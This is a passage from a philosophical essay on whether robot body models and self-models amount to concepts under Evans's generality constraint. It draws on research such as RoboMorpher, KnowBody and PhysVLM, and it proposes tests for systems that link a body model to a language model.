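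The robot can therefore use its model to represent postures it is not in. This is more than an ape can do with its practical grasp of "within reach", if that grasp consists only of stretching or climbing. It is also more than Body Schema Policy can do, since its latent schema is used only to produce the next batch of commands. So the robot model that most resembles a human body schema is less stimulus-independent than one that resembles a body structural description.

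Planning lets the humanoid use its self-model independently of its current posture and sensations, but not of its current goal. The light prompts the search, though not any particular posture within it. Every query serves one reach, which a person has set up, and the queries end when the planner finds a path. Someone on a train can wonder whether Anji is tired without having any such task. An engineer could make the program query random postures overnight, but nothing in the robot would use the answers.

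### One subject and a few kinds of predicate

In the row for its own arm, the robot can represent "is bent", because the joint readings give the elbow angle and the model gives the resulting shape. "Is too long for the gap" is harder, because it means that no way of stretching the arm out in the gap would fit. The self-model evaluates one posture at a time, so it can represent that a particular posture would hit the shelves, but not that every outstretched posture would. The planner doesn't supply that generalisation either. It sometimes failed to find a way past the board, but a failed search is not a representation that there is no way through.

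The model cannot represent "was damaged yesterday" at all, because none of its inputs stands for a time. It is almost as limited with negation. Its prediction that the body does not fill a point works as a denial about that point, but no part of the model means "not" in a way that could combine with anything else.

These gaps do not by themselves violate the generality constraint, because it only requires a thinker to be able to recombine the ideas it has. A robot with no idea of the past can still satisfy it. The gaps do make the constraint easier to satisfy, because a system with few predicates has few combinations to manage.

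The lack of a second subject is more serious. None of the 36 numbers indicates whose body they describe, because training has built one body into the network's weights. If an engineer sent the model joint readings from a second robot of the same build, it would predict that robot's shape correctly, but it would process the readings exactly as it processes the first robot's. The model needs no part that stands for its own robot, just as the Z-landers never need to mention Z-land when they talk about the rain.

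The humanoid's self-model fails Carruthers's weaker version of the generality constraint, because its idea of being bent never combines with another subject. A thermostat that can register only that one room is warm or cold fails for the same reason. One could say that the self-model passes the generality constraint itself trivially, because it has no second subject to swap in, but then the thermostat would pass too.

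### Why copying a person's pose does not add a second subject

The same robot can copy a person, but the order of processing shows that it does not represent the person's arm as raised and then its own. Before the self-model is used, separate steps reduce the person to 11 points and rescale them to fit the robot. For example, if the person's forearm is 26 cm long and points straight up, and the robot's is 20 cm long, the target for the robot's hand is 20 cm above the target for its elbow.

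By that stage, the only information left about the person is 11 positions in space. If an engineer typed in the same positions by hand, the search for the robot's joint angles would run the same way. The self-model represents only the robot's body, in one posture after another.

The part of the humanoid that finds the robot in a picture comes closer to applying one predicate to two bodies. It produces the same list of numbers for two identical robots with their left arms raised in the same way, and after training this list is close to the one produced from the joint readings of a robot in that pose. The robot therefore has something like a shared code for a raised arm, whether it senses the arm through its joints or sees it on another robot through a camera. Mina needed this kind of link between the bend she feels and the bend she sees.

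However, the program uses this code only to pick the outline that fits best. It discards the other outline and makes no further use of the information that the other robot's arm is up. When a person is in the picture, training does not even reward the network for encoding the person's pose accurately.

### Networks that take a body as input

An engineer can give a model a second subject by making the body an input instead of a constant. The equations for the two-link arm already allow this, since they work for any link lengths and joint angles. Researchers have recently trained networks that do something similar for much more complicated robots.

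Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMorpher*, trained a network on 40 million pairs, each consisting of a robot arm's description and a set of joint angles. Because collecting so much data from physical robots would have been impractical, they surveyed 33 descriptions of existing arms and wrote a program that generated new six- and seven-joint arms with broadly similar link lengths. They computed the correct position of every link using ordinary forward kinematics. The network compresses each joint's angle into a short code, then uses the code and the robot's description to recover the angle and the positions of the links.

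Lin and colleagues tested the network on arms it had not seen in this training. For five groups of existing robots, the average error in link position was between 3.5 and 9.2 mm. For newly generated arms it was 8.4 mm, and 90 percent of the errors were under 19 mm, but the worst was 75 cm, so the network occasionally misplaces a link by a large part of the arm's length. These figures measure only geometry. When the researchers used the network to help control robots, they trained the controller on demonstrations with the same arms they tested it on, and they warn that their results do not show that control transfers to an unseen body.

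The second example does test control on unseen bodies. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. This one predicts how four-legged robots move. It receives the robot's recent movements and commands, along with a short list of numbers that describe the body, including leg segment lengths, distances between the hips, total mass and motor strength relative to weight. The researchers trained a controller entirely on the world model's predicted movements and compared it with a controller that received the same list of numbers but had no world model.

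To test both controllers on a robot, the researchers trained them from scratch on seven other robots, then gave them the new robot's description without further training. The table shows the average number of steps each controller completed in simulation, out of a maximum of 1,000, and the result for a controller trained only on the new robot.

| Unseen robot | Controller with world model | Controller without world model | Controller trained on that robot |
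|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | 949 | 530 | 981 |
| Unitree Go1 | 974 | 602 | 996 |
| Unitree B2 | 925 | 337 | 961 |

The researchers then ran the controller with the world model on a physical ANYmal-D and a physical Go1 for ten one-minute trials each, and neither robot fell.

The result for B2 bears most directly on recombination. B2 is large, heavy and strong, and no robot in its training group combined its weight, stance and motor strength, so the model had to combine features that had appeared only in other combinations. But it may not have done this by representing each feature separately. The researchers point out that a robot's physics changes smoothly as its limbs get longer or heavier, so a network can handle an unfamiliar body partly by interpolating between similar ones. Similarly, a child who has seen balls of many sizes can predict how a new one will bounce without an idea of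 size that also applies to houses.

These networks can represent many bodies and combine each with many movements, so they do much better on Carruthers's version of the constraint than the humanoid's self-model does. Their range is narrow, however, and the quadruped model accepts only four-legged robots with three segments per leg and 12 joints. Evans would allow some limits of this kind, since bending a knee doesn't apply to a crate. But a crate can be too long for a gap, just as a leg can, and the model cannot represent the crate.

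### A parameter for "which body" and a thought about oneself

When the quadruped model runs on a Go1, the numbers in its body input describe that Go1. The robot might therefore seem to represent itself as one body among others, which is close to what Evans required for thoughts about oneself.

The numbers describe the Go1 because someone extracted them from its design file. If an engineer loaded the B2's file instead, the input would describe the B2, and nothing in it would show that it described the wrong robot. Similarly, Oedipus had a description of Laius's killer that was true of Oedipus himself, but he did not connect it with himself.

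Unlike the description, the robot's sensor readings always come from its own body. The world model combines the two, so the robot's actual movements can influence the model's predictions and partly compensate for an inaccurate description. When the researchers corrupted the description by 20 percent, the controller with the world model completed about 80 percent as many steps as before, while the controller without it completed about a third as many. But the model doesn't replace the faulty numbers, and it has no way to represent that they describe some other robot.

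A stronger candidate would be a warehouse robot that stored ten descriptions, one for each machine there, and had a single model that could make predictions about any of them. It would identify its own description by moving and comparing each prediction with its sensor readings, and would change its answer if an engineer refitted its legs. That would resemble Mina finding her dot on the floor plan. Existing robots can already do parts of this. The four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built chose movements that distinguished between competing models of its body, and the humanoid picks out its own outline from two.

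Naming the variable "self" would add nothing to the warehouse robot. On Evans's account, an idea of oneself has special links with action and with certain sources of information. The robot would have versions of both links, since the description it identified as its own would govern its movements and respond to its own joint readings. It is less clear whether the robot would also understand that it is one machine among others. It could treat all ten descriptions alike and still do nothing with nine of them except rule them out.

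### The lookup-table objection

All of this assumes that a network's ability to accept new combinations counts as recombining. A sceptic can object that it shows only how the network's designers arranged its inputs. A lookup table for the two-link arm, with angles in whole degrees, would need 360 × 360 entries, or 129,600. Once filled in, it would return the hand's position for every combination of shoulder and elbow angle. A table for a hundred different arms would need about 13 million entries and would cover every one of those arms in every posture. Nobody would say that such a table had an idea of an elbow. A function's inputs are not concepts merely because any value of one can go with any value of another.

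The objection is a good one, because Evans's constraint concerns a thinker's abilities as well as which thoughts they can produce. Someone who thinks that Anji is tired and that Anji is tall uses the same ability to think of Anji both times. The entries in the table have nothing like this in common. Fitting a shorter forearm makes every entry wrong, and correcting one leaves the other 129,599 wrong.

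Chen and Tan's kinematic model, by contrast, represents the line about which the elbow turns only once and uses it in every posture. What the program learns about one joint therefore carries over to postures in which other joints also move. For example, the program learned how a simulated gripper opens from images in which the arm stayed still and the gripper took five different openings. It then applied the learned direction to 4,000 new images in which the arm and gripper moved together, and its pictures of the gripper were more accurate than pictures that left the gripper closed.

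Chen and Tan's comparison of the two Panda models, which differed only in their joint axes, also helps test whether the axes explain the model's successes. The less accurate axes made reaching worse for every target. In 50 trials of picking up an object and putting it down, the average error rose from 2.8 to 13.2 mm at the grasp and from 3.2 to 19.2 mm at the placement. Changing one shared part of the model affected a range of actions, as expected if the arm's successes had a common source. If Evans's abilities are whatever states serve as such a common source in a thinker, a joint axis could reasonably count as a simple example.

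The same case is harder to make for a network, because nobody can point to the part that stands for the elbow. When Lin and colleagues trained a version of their network without link positions, the success rate of the controller that used it fell from 23.3 to 5.3 percent over ten tasks with generated arms. The relation between joint angles and positions evidently contributed to many different actions. But the network processes each code together with the robot's description, so the same code can stand for different elbow angles on different arms. A predicate like "is bent", by contrast, should contribute the same thing to a thought whichever arm the thought is about.

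Even a part that a model reuses everywhere may be limited in what it can combine with. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of concepts, gives the example of contour lines on a map. Their spacing represents the steepness of the land, so the mapmaker can't also use it to represent who owns the land. A sentence has no such restriction, because joining a subject to a predicate does not represent any particular relation in the world. A joint axis is limited in a similar way to the contour lines, since the model can combine it with any angle of rotation but not with representations of insurance or of yesterday's fall.

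Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, similarly argue that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are probably nonconceptual, because their structure seems to differ from that of beliefs and desires. Their argument concerns maps of places, but a model that stores where joints and surfaces are looks like the same sort of representation. The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds only in part. Some self-models do have reusable abilities that a lookup table lacks, but these abilities are limited to geometry, while Evans was describing a thinker who could combine an idea of their arm with any property they understood.

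### Becoming more objective by degrees

So far, the assessment has treated concepts as something a system either has or lacks. In the early 1990s, some philosophers and computer scientists tried instead to explain how a system could acquire them gradually. Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, argued that classical cognitive science explained the mind through relations between concepts, and that this kind of explanation did not suit *connectionism*, which models the mind with neural networks.

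Ron Chrisley took up the idea with a simulated agent. Chrisley and Holland (1994) explain in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* that a representation of something is objective if it presents the thing as able to exist while nobody perceives it. Representations can be more or less objective, and learning to find one's way around is a good example of how they become more so. At first, an agent may represent a place only as where it ends up after turning left and then right. Later, it may represent the place as the same one whichever route it takes.

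Their agent lived in a simulated world of 81 squares, nine by nine. Each square gave it one of only 16 possible sensations, so many squares felt alike. The agent travelled along a route of about 30 moves and then trained two small networks on its memory of the trip. One network, T, took a code for the current place and a move, and returned a code for the next place. The other, D, took the code for a place and returned the expected sensation. To predict what it would sense after going north and then east from place a, the agent calculated

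expected sensation = D(T(T(a, north), east))

The networks had no predefined code for each place. At first, the agent typically used a different code each time it came to a square, depending on how it had got there. Sometimes the codes for one square later became interchangeable, meaning they led to the same predictions, and the agent could then recombine what it had learned. If it had left a square eastwards on one visit and southwards on another, it could now predict the result of going south at a point where it had previously gone east. The networks could take any pairing of code and move as input from the start, but the predictions were correct only once the agent had a stable way of representing the place. The ability therefore wasn't built into the form of the inputs, as it is in a lookup table.

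Holland found a problem with this evidence. The codes also tended to converge for two different squares that merely felt the same, so convergence might mean only that the agent was grouping similar sensations. Chrisley and Holland therefore measured both things at once:

systematicity = (average similarity of predictions from codes for the same place) − (average similarity of predictions from codes for different places)

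The researchers tested seven kinds of route past two squares that felt identical. The agent did best when it always entered a square from the same direction and left it in several directions. Leaving in several directions gave it experience of the square's neighbours, which differed from those of the other square. It did worst when it entered from several directions and always left by the same one. Its score then fell below zero, which means its codes for different places were more alike than its codes for the same place. The researchers had expected routes that both entered and left in several directions to come second, but they came near the bottom. The agent generalised by combining moves it had already made, but it did not predict the results of moves it had never tried.

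Holland's problem also applies to body models. A more objective body model would represent the robot's left hand the same way whether the information came from joint readings, a camera or touch, and would represent an identical hand on another robot differently. The humanoid's outline codes meet the first requirement in part, because they link joint readings to camera images. They fail the second when two identical robots hold the same pose. As with the squares, their surroundings and what happens next would distinguish the two robots, but the outline codes include neither.

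Cussins, in *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought*, later gave an account of objectivity that adds another requirement. Someone looking for a house may have an address on a street grid, a map, a friend's directions and a memory of what the house looks like. Each is a different *frame of reference*, and any of them could be wrong. The person keeps track of the right house by using them to correct one another. On this view, objectivity comes from the ability to coordinate several partial perspectives and does not require one perfect description free of any perspective. By contrast, readers can identify Piggy, the boy in *Lord of the Flies*, only within the novel, so there is no real boy against whom they could check the story.

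A robot that relied on its self-model alone would be in a similar position with its own hand. When the two-link arm had a shortened forearm, nothing in its model could have revealed the mistake. Some robots already coordinate two frames. The program that identified an unplugged motor checked camera data against motor commands, but the researchers had written in that comparison to diagnose damage. Cussins's account seems to call for something more flexible, since a person can set up a new frame of reference when the old ones fail.

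Cussins also discusses Evans's claim that people with an objective model of the world must grasp that they have "a location somewhere in the model". Cussins compares this to the "you are here" pointer on a map, which is not part of the map and moves as the person moves. For a body model, the map would correspond to a model of many bodies, like the quadruped model, and the pointer to whatever marks one of them as the robot's own. An engineer sets the pointer in the quadruped model. The imagined warehouse robot would set its own, which would make it more objective by this measure, even if it never reached Evans's standard.

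Saying that the robot represents "that its elbow is bent" at each stage of this progress would be misleading, since this suggests that it has a concept of an elbow. *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) argues that "that" clauses do not work for nonconceptual content, and that describing such content requires an understanding of how embodied systems operate. For the humanoid, a description might give the joint reading, the points the model predicts the arm will fill, and the postures the planner then rejects.

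Greater objectivity would also improve only one side of the grid. A robot that learned to keep track of its own arm across joint readings, cameras and touch, and to tell it from every similar arm in the building, would have a much better claim to an idea of its arm as a particular thing. But it could still represent only where the arm was and how it moved, not that the arm was insured or had hit a door the day before.

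## Joining a body model to a language model

A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text, easily handles ideas that a self-model cannot represent, such as insurance. An engineer could connect the two, so that the self-model supplied information about one particular body and the language model combined it with everything else. The self-model would then only need to supply information to a system that already combines ideas freely, rather than satisfy the generality constraint alone.

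### From a question to a movement

Suppose the two-link arm now has a language model, a camera and an occupancy model of its body. A box 8 cm square stands on the table with its centre at (0.20, 0.24) m, and the arm points straight out to the right. Someone asks, "Could you reach behind that box?"

The language model has to turn this into a question about itself, "Could I reach behind that box?", and then into one that the body model can process. It finds the box in the camera image and picks a point on the far side from the shoulder, say (0.325, 0.392). That point is 51 cm from the shoulder, within the arm's 55 cm reach. The body model finds two postures that would put the hand there, one with the elbow to the right of the box and one with the elbow to the left. In both, the arm clears the box by about 1 cm.

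The planner then checks how the arm would get into each posture. The upper arm is 30 cm long and the nearest corner of the box is only 26 cm from the shoulder, so the arm would hit the box if the elbow went round to the left. The route on the right is clear. The language model can now answer, "Yes, if I go round the right-hand side", and pass the planned joint angles to the controller.

So far, the language model has only translated. It contributes more if it adds, "The gap is only a centimetre and the box is full of glasses, so I should move it first." The body model supplies the one-centimetre measurement but cannot represent glass or breaking.

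Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) built part of this chain in *PhysVLM*. Their program tries sets of joint angles within a robot's limits, calculates where each set would put the hand, and stores the region the hand can reach. It then greys out everything beyond that region in a depth image from the robot's camera and gives the resulting map to a vision-language model. On questions about what six robots could reach, their model scored 71.0 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 57.0 without the map and 61.3 with it. The map would not be enough to answer the question about the box, because it does not account for obstacles and covers only surfaces the camera can see.

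### KnowBody

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with KnowBody, a system in which a language model uses a body model while controlling a real arm. KnowBody is a *harness*, the software that gives a model its observations, carries out its decisions and returns the results. The language model is GPT-6, which can also interpret images. It is "frozen", meaning its weights never change, so anything the system learns about the arm goes into the body model or a separate store of rules about what actions do.

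The body model is deliberately partial, and the language model can send it three kinds of query. The first is about which way the hand should move to shift the wrist camera's view in a given direction. The second is about where the working part of the hand or tool is relative to a target. The third is about whether the arm can reach a position and, separately, whether it can get there along a continuous path. Each reply is "supported", "unknown" or "invalid". For the box on the table, KnowBody could confirm that the joints allow the movement, but clearance from an unmeasured object would remain unknown.

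Writing with a marker shows why the language model needs these queries. It can recognise a "7" and plan the strokes, but the robot accepts commands for the position of its hand, and the ink comes out at the tip of the pen. The harness converts one into the other:

hand position = wanted tip position − offset from hand to tip

If the marker's tip is 15 cm below the hand's reference point, the hand has to stop 15 cm above the paper. If the marker then slips 1 cm upwards in the grip, the same command leaves the tip 1 cm short of the paper. KnowBody stores the offset between hand and tip as a temporary fact that expires when the robot takes a new grip, and stores the geometry of the fingers separately.

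The body model used a single recording of the robot putting some bread in a basket to learn how the view from the wrist changes as the hand moves. The structure of the arm came from the hardware description, and the positions of working parts came from separate measurements, so the robot did not discover its whole body by moving.

KnowBody can revise its body model, but only between attempts and after testing the new estimate on fresh data. A revision also affects what the system has learned from experience. Suppose it has a rule that an apple stays put if the fingertip stops more than 5 mm short of it, and new measurements show that the finger is 4 mm longer than in the model. The records of whether the apples moved are still correct, but every gap was 4 mm smaller than recorded. The harness recalculates the gaps from the original recordings and withholds the rule until new trials confirm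 a corrected version.

Lou and colleagues compared KnowBody with the same language model in OpenAI's ordinary Codex harness, with learning between trials switched off. They also ran π₀.₅-DROID, a policy trained on robot demonstrations, on the same arm.

| Task | KnowBody | Same model, ordinary harness | π₀.₅-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 19 of 20 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 20 |
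| Pick up a marker and write a digit | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 20 |
| Pour water between bottles | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 20 |

KnowBody's four failures were one pushing trial, one writing trial and two pouring trials. A trial failed if the system used up its allowance of decisions or could not continue by itself, for example after dropping something. KnowBody also needed fewer decisions when it succeeded, averaging 45.3 in its successful writing trials, while the ordinary harness needed 69 in its only success.

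Each task had four trials, and the difference on apple pushing was a single trial, but chance would not usually produce overall totals as far apart as 12 and 4 out of 16. It is less clear that the body model caused the difference, because KnowBody also differs from the system it was compared with in how it organises the language model's memory and in using separate calls to check whether a step has worked. Testing a version with the same memory and checks but no body queries would isolate the body model's contribution.

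In another experiment, Lou and colleagues let the system keep what it learned. Between its first and fifth successes, the number of decisions fell from 17 to 10 for the duck, 19 to 9 for the apple, 45 to 32 for writing and 71 to 48 for pouring. These figures leave out failed attempts, so they don't show whether the system succeeded more often.

### A robot that had to work out what it was

KnowBody's language model receives a description of its arm. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave a language model no such description and tested whether it could infer what body it had from sensor data. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a four-wheeled robot, which a navigation program steered around a laboratory for three and a half minutes. The model received the robot's position, speed and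 acceleration, the distances to nearby obstacles, camera images and a summary of its own earlier answers. The researchers asked it 657 times how big it was, how it was moving, what it was and what it could see. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored each answer from 0 to 5, with access to the correct details.

The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. Its answers soon settled on a mobile indoor robot, and its average identity score was 3.27. Its size estimates were worse, with an average estimated length of 24 cm for a robot 54 cm long. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as an inspection drone.

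*Embodied Artificial Cognition* (Dellibarda Varela, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, includes an answer from the model that helps to explain the drone. Interpreting a log of numbers, the model misread an upward acceleration of 10.2 m/s² as a sign that it was jumping or flying. Any stationary robot would produce a similar reading, because an accelerometer at rest registers the floor holding it up against gravity as an upward acceleration of about 9.8 m/s².

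Prior knowledge could explain most of the correct answers too. The prompt, which the thesis prints in full, avoids the word "robot". But it gives obstacle distances in eight directions and orientation as a quaternion, a four-number format common in robotics software. A model trained on enough text about robots could guess what produces such data. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite the model's "vast pre-trained knowledge" to explain why its idea of what it was seemed to shape how it interpreted its movement, rather than the reverse.

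The prompt also told the model that the data were its own, by saying that the camera was attached to "your physical structure" and that the things in the picture were not itself. The model only had to say what kind of thing had produced the log. It also had no control over the robot, so it could not use the link between command and movement that Stoytchev's robot had relied on. The scores were much the same when a person drove the robot instead of the navigation program.

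In one run, the model received its entire history instead of a summary and repeatedly identified itself as a "living being (human)". A simple control would be to give it another robot's log and ask, "What is this?" If it scored just as well, the original experiment would have measured how well it recognises types of robot.

### Three verdicts on the combined system

Even if a system like KnowBody could answer the question about the box, move accordingly and discuss whether its arm was insured, people could still disagree about what its body model had achieved.

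On a *whole-system view*, the system meets the generality constraint and the body model does not, just as Mina combines ideas although the receptors in her elbow don't. This fits Evans's position that information from the body is nonconceptual until a thinking system uses it. It also means that a self-model never satisfies the constraint, however good it is. A thermostat connected to the same language model would contribute to thoughts about warm rooms in the same way, without meeting the constraint itself.

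This view depends on the language model's ability to recombine ideas. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes a test in which models had to use four familiar concepts in a sentence in a set order. They usually included all four but followed the order much less often. Newer models may do better, and Evans treated full generality as an ideal that people only approximate. Such results are stronger evidence that models lack perfect recombination than that they fail looser versions of the constraint.

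A *use view* is more favourable to the body model, because it holds that a state becomes conceptual by playing the right part in reasoning. If the body model's estimate of the arm's length leads the system to conclude that it needs a stick, that Tom could manage without one and that the arm won't fit in its case, the estimate functions as a concept. KnowBody gives this view some support, because correcting a body estimate leads the harness to re-examine the rules that relied on it. The language model can also influence the body model by choosing movements that test an estimate. Influence may likewise run both ways between the human body schema and body image.

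But a tape measure can also change what someone concludes about a crate, and nobody thinks the marks on the tape become conceptual. KnowBody's body model is rather like the tape, since it returns numbers and the language model does the reasoning. The use view is more plausible for PhysVLM, where an encoder feeds the map of reachable space into the language model's network without first turning it into words. A person who judges that their elbow is bent may likewise go straight from the feeling to the judgment.

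According to a *report view*, the language model is only reading reports about a body, as it could about any machine. An engineer in another city could send the same queries, receive the same replies and steer the arm round the box without thinking of the arm as part of themselves. PhysVLM is trained on third-person questions about whether an object is in "the robot's reachable space". Replacing "the robot's" with "my" would not change how the system arrives at its answer.

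In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) make the broader complaint that such models describe bodily actions "without ever performing them". This is less true of a model that controls a robot arm. But they also think a system needs internal states to regulate, as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar, and a model of joints and links would not provide such states.

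### Knowing which body is one's own

The report view would be much less convincing if the system treated the modelled body as its own. The obvious way to do this is to write "You are the robot with serial number 0417" in the prompt. The language model could then reason from "Robot 0417 can reach 55 cm" and "I am robot 0417" to "I can reach 55 cm."

A thinker may not recognise themselves in a true description, as Oedipus did not, and adding an identifying number does not solve the problem. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, adapts an example from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. Reading the hero's service number would not help the soldier recognise himself unless he already knew that the number was his. The robot has the same difficulty with "0417". If someone moved the serial-number plate to another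 arm, the system would reason just as smoothly but reach conclusions about the wrong body.

Even a correct description of the body may not help much in practice. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) told nine vision-language models that they controlled a blue humanoid with a camera at eye level, then gave them 1,218 simulated tasks, such as finding a sofa and sitting on it. A separate program handled balance and limb movements. The best model completed 16.8 percent of the tasks. It detected the target nearly every time the target was in view, but the models often failed to track where their own body was, whether they had arrived and whether they had bumped into something. None of them had a body model to query, so the result does not show how much one would help.

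KnowBody also uses descriptions. Each reply from its body model carries an identifier for the body it concerns, and the prompt begins, "You are a frozen multimodal robot policy", which describes a decision-making program rather than an arm. Yet KnowBody has a working connection to a particular body, because its commands always go to one arm and its joint readings always come from that arm.

Defenders of the combined system could argue that connecting the body model to the language model is enough for "my" to refer to the system's own body. People don't identify their own bodies by description either. On Perry's account, an idea counts as an idea of oneself because of its links with certain sources of information and with action. Evans also emphasised these links. If a body model directly and reliably informs both the system's use of "I" and its actions, then the system can use "my elbow is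 bent" about its own body without identifying that body by a description such as a serial number. Engineers made the connection and could make it differently, but defenders could reply that surgeons could in principle reroute a person's nerves too.

This reply also weakens the comparison with the engineer in another city. The engineer has their own body to call "I", so they don't use the word for the arm, whereas the robot's language model has no body other than the arm. But one language model in a data centre might serve ten arms at once, and "I" might then refer to the program instead, or to nothing definite.

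A link to the right body would meet only part of Evans's requirement, since a thinker must also understand that they are one thing among many. The language model may be able to supply this understanding, because it can reason about robots in general. The system must use the same "I" when it combines the two. From "I am 70 cm wide" and "anything 70 cm wide is too wide for that door", it should conclude that it needs another route, and then take it. If the width came from the body model but the "I" in the conclusion came from the prompt's description of some other robot, the system would have produced a sentence without thinking about itself.

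### Tests that could separate the verdicts

Researchers could test for a link between the body model and the language model by altering the robot's body or its body model without telling the language model, then checking whether the robot's speech, inferences and movements change together.

Researchers could start by secretly replacing the two-link arm's body model with one in which the forearm is 20 cm long instead of 25 cm. The modelled reach would then be 50 cm, and the point behind the box is 51 cm away. The system should say that it can't reach the point, work out that a short stick would help, and stay where it is. If it says it can reach the point because the prompt still lists a 25 cm forearm, while the planner refuses to move, then its speech and its actions depend on different sources. The distant engineer would pass this test too, so a pass would show that the system relies on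 the body model, but not that it treats the body as its own.

A twin robot would test that more directly. Two identical arms stand side by side, and the language model receives joint readings from both, labelled A and B, but sends commands only to arm A. Partway through, the researchers switch the labels. A system that depended on the description "I am arm A" would start saying "my elbow is bent" whenever its twin's elbow bent. A system with a direct link would detect that its commands now moved the arm labelled B, and would use "I" for that arm. It should also be able to say that the twin's elbow is bent, which would provide the second subject that self-models lack.

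Next, the researchers could damage a joint by locking the elbow at 45 degrees. The hand is then always 51 cm from the shoulder, so the arm can still reach behind the box by swinging round from the right, but it can no longer touch the near side. A language model that had merely read "elbow fault" might answer that the arm can reach neither place. One that used the body model should answer that the arm can reach only behind the box, and move accordingly. It should also infer that the arm will no longer fold into its case, and not draw the same conclusions about its twin.

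In each test, the researchers would have to rule out good guesses. Geiping (2026) faced this problem in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, after training language models to report on their own internal workings, such as which of many small subnetworks had processed a given word. Geiping requires, among other conditions, that a report change when the internal state changes, even if the text the model receives stays the same. Sometimes two subnetworks were so nearly tied that a rounding difference decided between them. The trained models could name one of the pair but did no better than chance at identifying which had been used. The equivalent test for a robot would be to bend its elbow out of the camera's sight and repeat the question word for word.

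These tests bear mainly on the report view. The whole-system and use views predict the same behaviour from a successful system but differ on whether the body model's own states become conceptual. To compare them, researchers could replace the body model with a person who typed the answer to every query. If the system reasoned just as well, the body model would have contributed nothing to its thinking beyond reports, which would count against the use view. If the system lost some ability that typed answers could not restore, such as using the feel of a posture to judge which of two awkward reaches was riskier, that would be evidence for the use view.
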